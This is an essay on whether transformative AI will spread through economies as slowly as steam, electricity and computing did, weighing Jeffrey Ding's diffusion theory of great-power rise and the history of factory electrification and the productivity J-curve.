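# Whether transformative AI will spread as slowly as steam, electricity and computing

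## The question and the terms it uses

Steam power, electricity and the computer each took decades to change how whole economies work. Economists call such technologies general-purpose technologies, and many now put artificial intelligence in the same class. Whether AI will also take decades matters for national strategy. If it does, a government may gain more from helping its firms, schools and hospitals use AI than from having the most capable system a few months before a rival. If AI spreads much faster, or if its owner can gain power from it without spreading it at all, putting adoption first could be a serious mistake.

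The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by their time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes this as the time a human would need for the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Anyone can now rent a system that often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more.

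National statistics have hardly changed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour in American non-farm business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, close to the country's average since the Second World War. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for the quarter alone, but quarterly figures are volatile, and neither rate is high enough to indicate an industrial revolution.

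Part of this gap probably reflects limits in AI's ability rather than slow adoption. AI does best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Much paid work is closer to designing an evaluation than to passing one. Still, earlier technologies also disappointed economists for years after they plainly worked, which is the basis for comparing AI with steam and electricity.

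### What makes a technology general-purpose

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General-Purpose Technologies*, who gave three criteria. The technology must be pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input. It must have inherent potential for technical improvement, so that it keeps getting better and cheaper long after it first appears. And it must have "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it.

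The electric motor qualifies easily. Factories, farms, railways and households came to use it. It became smaller, cheaper and more efficient over several decades. Engineers in other industries used it to invent the domestic refrigerator, the washing machine and the portable drill.

The railway is harder to classify. Nearly every industry shipped goods by rail, and engines, rails and signals improved for a century, so the only doubt is whether the railway led to invention in the industries that used it. A textile mill with a railway siding could buy cotton more cheaply and sell cloth further away, but its engineers gained nothing new to build with. However, meat packers in Chicago created a new kind of business around the refrigerated wagon, and mail-order houses did the same with cheap long-distance freight. Whether the railway counts depends on how much weight one gives to such cases.

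The same two economists also gave a reason why a free market might exploit these technologies slowly. A better motor makes it more rewarding to invent machines that use motors, and more such machines make it more rewarding to improve the motor. Each inventor bears the whole cost of an improvement but collects only part of the benefit. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the working paper behind their article, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) expected "too little, too late" innovation on both sides if makers and users deal with each other only through ordinary sales. Each side also has trouble forecasting what the other will invent, which slows both further.

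None of the three criteria concerns speed, so a technology could meet all of them and transform an economy in five years. Steam, electricity and computing spread slowly, but there are several possible explanations for that, and AI could belong to the same class without spreading slowly too.

### From invention to diffusion

Disputes about how fast a technology spreads often arise because people choose different start and end points. Economists distinguish four stages. Invention is the first demonstration that a thing can work. Innovation turns the invention into a product or process that someone can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or government body to use it. Diffusion is the growth of adoption and depth of use across a whole economy.

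The transistor went through all four. The invention came in December 1947, when physicists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, made the first working transistor. Innovation followed when manufacturers learned to produce transistors reliably and put them into goods for sale, beginning with hearing aids at the end of 1952 and a pocket radio in 1954. IBM adopted the transistor later in the 1950s, when it decided to build its computers without vacuum tubes. Diffusion happened through thousands of such decisions in one industry after another, and it was very uneven. Even AT&T didn't put its first production-model electronic telephone exchange into service until 1965, and it took decades more to replace its electromechanical ones.

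An adoption lag is the time between a technology's first practical form and some stated level of use, so it means little unless that level is named. The transistor reached its first consumer product about five years after its invention, but took nearly eighteen to reach the telephone exchange. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, modeled this unevenness and used the transistor to study which sectors adopt early and which lag. In their model, each sector's adoption sets off its own cycle of slow and then faster growth, and the whole economy reaches sustained growth only at the end of the sequence.

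A general-purpose technology takes a long time to reach the end of the sequence. On a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding described diffusion as the spread of a technology across a population of users, and said that for general-purpose technologies this population is essentially every sector of the economy. Individuals adopted ChatGPT extraordinarily fast, and it reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI each count as a user.

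*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation RAND's review of forecasts, applies a similar division to AI. It distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when the economy will change. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 can therefore both be right.

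### Transformative AI, complements and substitutes

Sarma and colleagues trace the term transformative AI to Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or into the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. The tenfold standard is demanding, because an economy that grows by 2% a year would have to grow by 20%, which would double its size in less than four years.

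Under Karnofsky's wording, AI counts as transformative only once it has changed the economy. Transformative AI would then have spread already by definition, and nobody could ask whether it will spread slowly. The question makes sense only if the term covers AI that is *able* to change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if nobody has yet used it that way. Like the steam engine, such AI need not match people at everything.

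Much depends on whether transformative AI would complement workers or substitute for them. A technology complements workers when it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does the work in their place. Suppose a translation firm has *L* translators who each produce one unit of work a day. A tool that doubles their speed raises the firm's daily output to 2*L*. Adding *m* copies of a machine that translates unaided, each as productive as one translator, raises it to *L* + *m*. Without translators, the tool produces nothing, but the machines still produce *m*. A firm that relies on the tool can grow only as fast as it can find and train translators, whereas a firm with the machines can grow as fast as it can pay for computing and find customers.

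Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that past machines mostly substituted for physical effort and complemented thought, while AI increasingly substitutes for cognitive work. The essay calls AI "synthetic labor", which can run without fatigue and which its owner can copy almost instantly. It also treats skill in using AI as a new form of human capital, which makes AI a complement to the people who have that skill. The same system can substitute for some work and complement other work, as when it drafts a contract and makes the lawyer who checks the draft more productive. The extreme case of substitution is the drop-in worker, an AI system that could take over a skilled job as a new employee would, with no redesign of the work around it. A technology that replaces workers can still need a great deal of other investment before it pays, as a driverless lorry needs maps, depots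 and a change in the law.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI to follow the old pattern, and for building national strategy on that expectation, has four premises.

1. Past general-purpose technologies paid off late because they needed complementary investment, that is, spending on skills, equipment, data, software, procedures and organisation.
2. Transformative AI needs investment of the same kind.
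3. AI cannot supply or bypass that investment much faster than people can.
4. A frontier lead, the time by which the most advanced developer or country is ahead of the next one, erodes before the leader can turn it into power.

Therefore a country's capacity for diffusion, and not its possession of the frontier, decides national advantage.

The conclusion is close to Ding's theory that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies rather than by inventing them first. The premises about delay draw on economic historians and on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor, along with Ding, for the view that diffusion will be slow. A critic can reject any one of the four premises, and the consequences differ a good deal depending on which one.

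Economic theory gives some support to the claim about the past. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg modelled an economy in which each new general-purpose technology prompts firms to invest in complementary inputs. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while firms develop those inputs, and growth picks up only when enough of them exist. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2019), add that much of this investment, which includes rethinking how production is organised, is intangible and often goes unmeasured. There are few historical cases, though, and they differ. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that electricity was adopted more broadly in the United States than information technology, while the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

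Someone who denies the first premise must explain the old delays in another way. Perhaps early steam engines and computers were poor and expensive, and buyers sensibly waited. In that case the wait depended on how fast the technology improved, and it would be short for a technology that improves in months. AI might still spread slowly, but history would no longer be a reason to think so.

Critics who deny that AI needs the same kind of investment are taking seriously the idea of a drop-in worker, an AI system that could fit into a firm as it is. Firms already have job descriptions, procedures, shared files and managers who know how to delegate, all developed for human employees. A drop-in worker would benefit from a century of this complementary investment from its first day. This is more plausible for work done entirely at a computer than for nursing or construction, so a critic could be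 right about only some sectors.

A different critic grants that the investment is necessary but expects AI to carry it out. Capable systems could write the connecting software, clean the data, draft the new procedures and train the staff. Sarma and colleagues report that the central idea of those who expect rapid diffusion is that advanced systems would solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Opponents of this view point to delays that more intelligence may not shorten, including those caused by regulatory approval, liability, building robots and factories, and organised resistance from workers and the public. The word "much" in the third premise matters here. If AI cut a thirty-year process to ten years, diffusion would still be slow by the standards of a technology race, but if AI cut it to two, the historical comparison would be of little use to a planner.

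Rejecting the fourth premise has the most drastic effect, because the conclusion about national advantage can then fail even if the claims about slow diffusion are all true. The fourth premise is that the frontier lead is shorter than the time the leader needs to convert it into power. If power comes only from a more productive economy, the first three premises imply that conversion takes a long time, so a lead of some months is worth little. But conversion could be much faster if a few military or intelligence agencies could use the system to great effect while the rest of the economy went on as before. The lead could also grow if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research by more than rivals can match. The extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

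For this reason, slow diffusion across an economy is compatible with very fast adoption by a few organisations. If an organisation that accounts for a thousandth of a country's output doubles its productivity, the national figure rises by only a tenth of one per cent. AI developers are the obvious candidates for fast adoption, since they need no one's permission to use their own systems and have the engineers to do it. METR examined one of them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic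 redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sarma and colleagues describe how such a pattern could lead to fast progress inside laboratories and little change in the economy outside, so that outsiders would see few signs of the new capabilities until a company decided to deploy them.

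## The theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The view that diffusion decides national advantage comes mainly from Jeffrey Ding, who teaches at George Washington University. In a 2024 article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, and a book published the same year, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that when one great power overtakes another economically after a technological revolution, it does so by spreading a new general-purpose technology across its economy faster and more thoroughly than its rivals do, whether or not it invented the technology.

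The claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. On ECIPE's podcast, Ding said that the book tries to explain only how technology made Britain the most productive economy, supposing that technology drove the country's rise. He concentrates on productivity because economic strength is the easiest kind of power to convert into other kinds, such as armed force and prestige, as he said in ChinaTalk's 2023 interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*.

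### The leading-sector account

Ding argues against the leading-sector account, whose best-known proponents are the political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson. On their view, a major invention creates a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in the late eighteenth century. The country that dominates this industry earns monopoly profits until foreigners copy it, and can spend them on further innovation and its armed forces. Daniel Drezner, quoted in FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summarised the idea as hegemony through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, notes that historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised this account. They attributed Britain's rise to textiles and iron, and America's to chemicals, steel and motor vehicles.

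Ding compares the two accounts on three dimensions.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's diffusion account |
|---|---|---|
| When the impact comes | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Late, often decades after the technology appears |
| Which phase gives the advantage | Innovation, which one country monopolises | Diffusion, at which one country does better than the rest |
| How widely growth is spread | Over a few new industries | Over most of the economy |

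If Gilpin, Modelski and Thompson are right, the country that makes a breakthrough should soon gain a productivity lead, mostly in the new industry. British cotton does not fit this prediction well. Output surged after mills adopted the spinning jenny and the water frame, but Wellisz reports that, according to Ding, textiles contributed only a small part of the later growth in British productivity, industrial production and income per head.

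The two accounts also lead to different policies. A government that accepts the leading-sector account will pay for research and try to keep its best inventions from other countries. One that agrees with Ding will worry more about whether medium-sized firms in unfashionable industries can hire people who know how to use those inventions.

### Skill infrastructure

Ding explains differences in diffusion mainly by skill infrastructure, the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. Its form has changed a good deal over time, from the mechanics' institutes that held night lectures during the First Industrial Revolution to the computer science degrees of the late twentieth century. Ding gave both examples in his reply to reviewers in an *Asia Policy* roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*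 (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

Skill infrastructure deals with a shortage of human capital and a failure of coordination. The shortage arises because a technology that every industry can use needs competent people in every industry, and private employers train too few of them. A firm that pays to train a worker may lose that worker to a competitor, as Ding pointed out in the podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (The New Bazaar, 2024). Colleges that serve all employers don't have this problem.

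Makers and users fail to coordinate because they cannot foresee each other's inventions, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. An engineering discipline gives them a common language and a meeting place. Its textbooks and standards spread one firm's solution to every graduate, and graduates who work for the users can tell the makers what those users need. Ding's modern example, also on The New Bazaar, is a standard procedure for fine-tuning a language model, which lets non-specialists adapt the model to their own industries.

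Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen pointed out in the roundtable that Ding describes what effective skill infrastructure achieves without specifying in advance which institutions will do so. If a training system counts as effective because the technology spread, it cannot also explain the spread. Ding accepted that he had not specified the institutions, and suggested that decentralised systems may respond faster when the demand for skills changes.

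Drezner, who also reviewed the book there, found it "devoid of politics". Ding answered that broad training benefits people who are too scattered to lobby for it. He usually illustrates this with the CHIPS and Science Act, America's 2022 law on semiconductors and research. It provided for both chip factories and the training of scientists and engineers, but the factories got more money and got it sooner.

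### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding's first case is Britain between about 1780 and 1840. France produced many of the major breakthroughs, so Britain had no clear advantage in famous inventors. But according to the economic historians Ding relies on, Britain had a higher average level of technical literacy. Its machinists and early mechanical engineers could install and maintain iron machinery in one trade after another, while France and the Netherlands mechanised more slowly.

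Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain to become the productivity leader, even though Germany dominated the chemical industry and made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs in 1913. American universities were behind in chemistry, and their best students went to Germany for doctorates. Ding attributes the American lead to interchangeable manufacture, which means making parts uniform enough to fit any copy of a product. The method depends on machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. It spread through the makers of sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods, and the number of workers who might use machine tools grew from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. Land-grant universities, which the federal government had endowed with land across the country, trained mechanical engineers well outside the elite institutions.

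Similarly, Germany had some of the world's leading electrical manufacturers, but by 1912 the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per head.

These figures are good evidence against the leading-sector account, which implies that Germany's monopoly should have made it the leader. They are weaker evidence for Ding's alternative, because they count the people who could have worked with machine tools and don't measure how much those tools added to output. The United States also had abundant minerals, a huge internal market and high wages, each of which gave manufacturers a reason to mechanise even if the engineering schools had been poor.

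Japan is the case in which a widely expected transition did not happen. In the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and in important semiconductor components. Japan's total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, reached about 90% of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding told ChinaTalk that this was because Japan adopted computers across its economy more slowly than the United States did, especially in services. Japan had too few software engineers. Its education ministry controlled the curriculum and concentrated on centres of excellence, while American universities set their own courses. Restrictive immigration rules also kept foreign programmers out of Japan, while American firms hired from the whole world.

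David Kang objected in the roundtable that Japan was never likely to catch up, because it had far fewer people. Ding replied that Japan, with about half America's population, had reached peaks of around 85% of American income per head and 71% of American total output. Those two figures cannot use the same prices, since half the people with 85% of the income would produce about 43% of the output. The 71% is so high largely because the yen was very strong in the mid-1990s. Kang is therefore probably right that Japan could not have matched America's total output. But Ding's theory is about productivity, and population doesn't explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up. Ding grants that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed, and it is hard to say how much computers mattered by comparison.

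### How far three cases can carry the theory

Ding studies three transitions, one of which did not take place, and that is a small number on which to base a general law about great powers. Ding partly makes up for this with a statistical chapter on software engineering skills and computerisation in a wider set of countries. That chapter can support the link between skills and diffusion, but the link from diffusion to leadership among great powers still rests on the three cases.

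Which technologies should count is also disputed. The usual list is steam, electricity and the computer, and Ding gave it on The New Bazaar. In his historical cases, however, he attributes the British lead mainly to mechanisation with iron machinery and the American lead to interchangeable manufacture. The Japanese case is the only one he explains mainly by a technology from the usual list. His main reason is that steam and electricity had their largest effects too late to explain these leads. But choosing among several technologies after the event makes it easier to find one that fits the theory.

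Drezner also objects that if nobody can recognise a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy, the theory is of little help to a government today. Ding answers that researchers can find early signs in patents. For instance, patents that cite machine learning come from a wider range of fields than patents that cite biotechnology. But early expectations can still be wrong. In 2003 an American official compared the promise of nanotechnology to something out of the Bible, and the technology has transformed very little so far.

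A more serious difficulty is that innovation and diffusion usually go together. Ding made this point to a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). A country that pioneers a method gets a head start in adopting it, and foreigners struggle to absorb it without the practical know-how of the people who developed it. The winners in the historical cases were also hardly latecomers to the technology that mattered. British engineers did much to create the machine-tool industry, contemporaries called interchangeable manufacture "the American system", and American firms led the world in computers. The cases show that a country can dominate a prominent new industry and still fall behind, but they are weaker evidence that a country can succeed without a leading position in the general-purpose technology itself.

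Ding has some evidence that separates the two. He cited a study to the senators in which research spending and patent rates tracked later productivity growth less closely than measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated, such as the number of books on a technology. The Soviet Union is another example. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and it had launched the first satellite, but its planned economy gave ordinary firms little reason to adopt new methods. Central planning also did a great deal of other damage, however.

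All three cases also compare countries that could get the technology within a few years of one another. Britain tried to prevent this by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but the artisans left anyway, and foreigners soon had working copies of the machines. If every country can get a technology, the gains depend on how each one uses it. Ding treats such access as normal. He told the Senate committee of an estimate that 93% of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity came from knowledge that originated abroad, and he told The New Bazaar that no single country would be able to monopolise a field as broad as AI. That may well be true, but there is no historical precedent for a leader that can deny rivals a general-purpose technology for as long as it takes to gain from it.

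### China's diffusion deficit

Ding has applied the theory to the rivalry between the United States and China, most fully in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024). A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Ding thinks China has one, and that the usual statistics on patents, publications and research spending therefore make its prospects look better than they are.

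Cloud computing is the example closest to AI, because most firms reach AI models through the cloud. In 2018 American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85%, more than double the Chinese rate, according to Ding's Senate testimony. China also ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information technology, while the United States ranked 16th. Ding regards the very fast spread of mobile payments and high-speed rail in China as exceptions, and points to the country's slow adoption of industrial software, smart sensors and robots.

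To compare skills, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29. In the ChinaTalk interview, he gave about 400 and 100 for a similar test. The United States leads in both comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on how the universities are counted.

For his broadest measure, he sorts the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, which a United Nations agency publishes, into those that reflect innovation and those that reflect diffusion. The averages below are world rankings for 2020, so a lower number is better.

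| | Innovation indicators | Diffusion indicators |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation and about 20 places behind it in diffusion. But the United States also ranked 15 places lower in diffusion than in innovation. The choice of indicators probably explains part of both gaps. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's three best universities and the research budgets of its three largest corporate spenders, and a big country will do well on these even if its average firm is backward. China ranked 33 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, more than twice the American gap, so the finding still holds, but less strongly.

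It is less clear that a shortage of engineers causes the deficit. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China’s Cloud* cites a 2014 McKinsey report that found Chinese firms spent only 2% of their revenue on information technology, half the global average. Many of them lacked the structured data and standard procedures that cloud software needs. Labour was also cheap, so a manager could hire more clerks instead of buying a system with uncertain returns. Such firms had good reason not to buy software, even if they could hire enough engineers. In UBS's *AI diffusion*, Ding himself says that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models at scale.

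Most of the figures are also old, dating from 2017 to 2021, and the host of Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* asked Ding whether China's large technology companies and its enthusiasm for open-source software might now be closing the gap. The gap at the frontier has narrowed. Ding told the senators in 2023 that China was years behind in large language models, and by late 2026 it was months behind. That narrowing counts against his forecast, but we would expect it if no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself.

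### Ordinary engineers in an economy with AI

Ding writes in the book that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most" for spreading a general-purpose technology. He therefore advises the United States to support community colleges, admit skilled immigrants, and help small businesses adopt AI, because these measures widen the pool of people who can put existing models to use.

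The advice depends on the assumption that people do the work of applying the technology, which was obviously true in the earlier cases. A steam engine could not redesign a mill, and a computer in 1985 could not write its own payroll program. An AI system that can write software and adapt other models might do some of the work of Ding's ordinary engineers. A country's supply of engineering skill would then depend partly on how much computing power it had and how good its models were. A lead in innovation would also be a lead in diffusion, so Ding's distinction between the two would matter much less. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and its own replication might drive its spread. Ding's reply does not address that question.

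He addressed it briefly on The New Bazaar, where he granted that AI might help build better AI but expected that people would still be needed to monitor and deploy it, and that firms would need to reorganise as factories did for electric power. He also allowed that the useful skills might be clear communication and a knowledge of the humanities, more than engineering.

When one of the ChinaTalk interviewers suggested that software spreads more easily than machinery, Ding conceded that his forecast of several decades might be "a bit outdated". He then pointed to measurements of the time from when 1% of an early-adopting industry uses a technology to when the median industry reaches 50%. By that measure, diffusion has become slightly faster but still takes decades. The measurements cover electricity and information technology, neither of which could do an engineer's work, so they can't show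 whether AI will be different.

Ding describes his method as an outside view, which predicts the course of AI from the record of similar technologies. He contrasts it with the inside view of people who follow the AI laboratories closely. He argues that people in Washington have heard too little of the outside view, though he does not claim that it is always right. His own forecast has hardly changed, and in *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, he still described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that would last for decades.

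In the Senate testimony, Ding said that his argument applied less to military power, and that it may be right to put innovation first when judging military strength or control over supply chains. He added that armed forces also find it hard to spread a new system through all their units, but a government may need only a few units to have it.

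## Why steam, electricity and computing took decades to raise productivity

The strength of Ding's outside view depends on the explanation for why earlier technologies took so long to raise productivity. Historians have studied this delay most closely in electrified factories. American manufacturers began to drive machinery with electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this forty-year gap famous in 1990, when he compared the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer, which had also yet to deliver the productivity gains economists expected. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the fullest account of what happened inside the factories, drawing on what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time.

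### Inside the electrified factory

In a factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned line shafts, long metal rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts even when the work called for a different order. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

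When factory owners first bought large electric motors, they used them to turn their existing shafts. In some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. Reusing the shafts was sensible, but it left the method of production unchanged and did not always save money. By 1891 electricity was usually cheaper than steam for a small workshop, but steam was still cheaper for a large plant, because big engines used coal efficiently and power companies could not yet supply large amounts of current at a low price.

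During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let a foreman switch off one department and leave the rest running. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of the total. The freedom to lay out a factory differently was worth more. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a plant in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, which a single system of shafts and belts could hardly have served. But a company could use this freedom fully only if it was putting up a new building.

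The last step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could have lighter roofs, skylights, and travelling cranes that reached any part of the plant. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the new factories could have a single storey, with materials moving quickly through them in a line. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. His evidence came from manufacturers who had chosen to convert early, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

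### Why owners waited

Even so, American factories adopted electric motors more slowly than gains of anything near that size would suggest. Motors made up less than 5% of the factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption of electricity in factories before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. Replacing a serviceable mill was often unprofitable because the owner lost a productive asset. One shoe factory in Maine was still using motors to turn line shafts in 1962. Companies building new factories did not face this loss, and power companies found it much easier to sell to them.

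Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity on site, so a manufacturer who wanted motors often needed a private power station too. By 1919 power companies supplied 57%, partly because steam turbines had made large stations much cheaper to build and run. State regulation also helped by freeing the companies from town governments and making it easier for them to join small local systems into regional networks. The real price of their electricity fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917.

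The machines themselves were another obstacle, because toolmakers had designed lathes and drills to be driven by belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Unit drive also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load.

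A factory that installed electric motors without rearranging its work gained little, and many owners needed expert help to do better. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering for free, which suggests that a lack of know-how was limiting its sales.

Productivity growth finally surged in the 1920s. According to figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

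Electricity was probably not the only cause of the rapid growth in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. This gave employers a new reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. By the late 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with over 5% in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience of high wages, and that American high schools were producing the adaptable workers the new factories needed.

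### Steam and computing

Steam fits this pattern less well. Devine points out that American manufacturers who switched from water power to steam did not have to redesign their factories, because the engine turned the same shafts as the water wheel had. These manufacturers chose steam because they could use it away from rivers and in dry seasons, or because it was cheaper.

The long wait for steam had more to do with the engine itself. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, but it burned so much coal that few people wanted one far from a pit. James Watt's improved engine used much less, but his patent kept competitors out until 1800. Steam also needed a lot of complementary investment outside the factory, above all in railways and ships. But many factory owners seem to have waited until the engine was worth buying, as a critic of the first premise would expect.

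Computing resembles electricity more than steam. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle that became known as Solow's paradox. Computers were already common at work by then. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites census surveys in which 25% of employed Americans used one in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, and 56% did in 2003. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about a decade later.

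Computers were slow to raise national productivity partly because they were a small part of the capital stock. According to David and Wright, computing equipment provided at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979. By 1992 the share was 18.4%. David and Wright also blame the design of the personal computer. Manufacturers built it for general use, so each business had to adapt it to its own tasks, and having a computer did not reliably make a business better at a particular job.

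New firms did a lot of the adapting in both periods, because they had no shafts to scrap in 1920 and no filing clerks to reassign in 1985. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, calculate that businesses that first became employers in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. New firms replace old ones in any twenty-year period, so this does not show that computers were responsible, but it gives an idea of how fast an economy can reorganise when existing employers are slow to change.

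### The productivity J-curve

The statistics may also have missed much of what businesses produced while they adapted. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that official figures first understate and later overstate productivity growth whenever a general-purpose technology needs a lot of intangible investment, such as new procedures and training.

Economists calculate total factor productivity growth as what remains of output growth after they subtract the contribution of the inputs:

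*g*<sub>A</sub> = *g*<sub>Y</sub> − *s*<sub>K</sub>*g*<sub>K</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>*g*<sub>L</sub>

Here *g*<sub>Y</sub>, *g*<sub>K</sub> and *g*<sub>L</sub> are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. If a firm builds a machine for its own use, statisticians count the machine as output in the year the firm builds it and as capital afterwards. If the firm spends the same money working out a better procedure, they mostly record neither output nor capital.

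Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It buys a new computer system, and for two years it takes ten workers off production to redesign its procedures. Measured output falls to 90 because it excludes the asset those ten workers are building, which grows by 10 units a year. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and with the new procedures the firm produces 110 units. It now has an unmeasured asset worth 20 units. If a machine of that value would cost 4 units a year to rent, then 4 of the 10 extra units are the return on the earlier investment, and only 6 are a gain in efficiency.

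| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Unmeasured investment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Services of the hidden asset | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Corrected productivity | 100 | 100 | 106 |

Measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in a J shape. In the third year it jumps by 22%, although the firm has become only 6% more efficient.

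Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for intangible investment, US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures would therefore have understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The effect was strong for software and weaker for computer hardware. Because the gap was still widening in 2017, the model implies that American businesses were still putting more into intangible assets than they were getting out, several decades after they first bought software.

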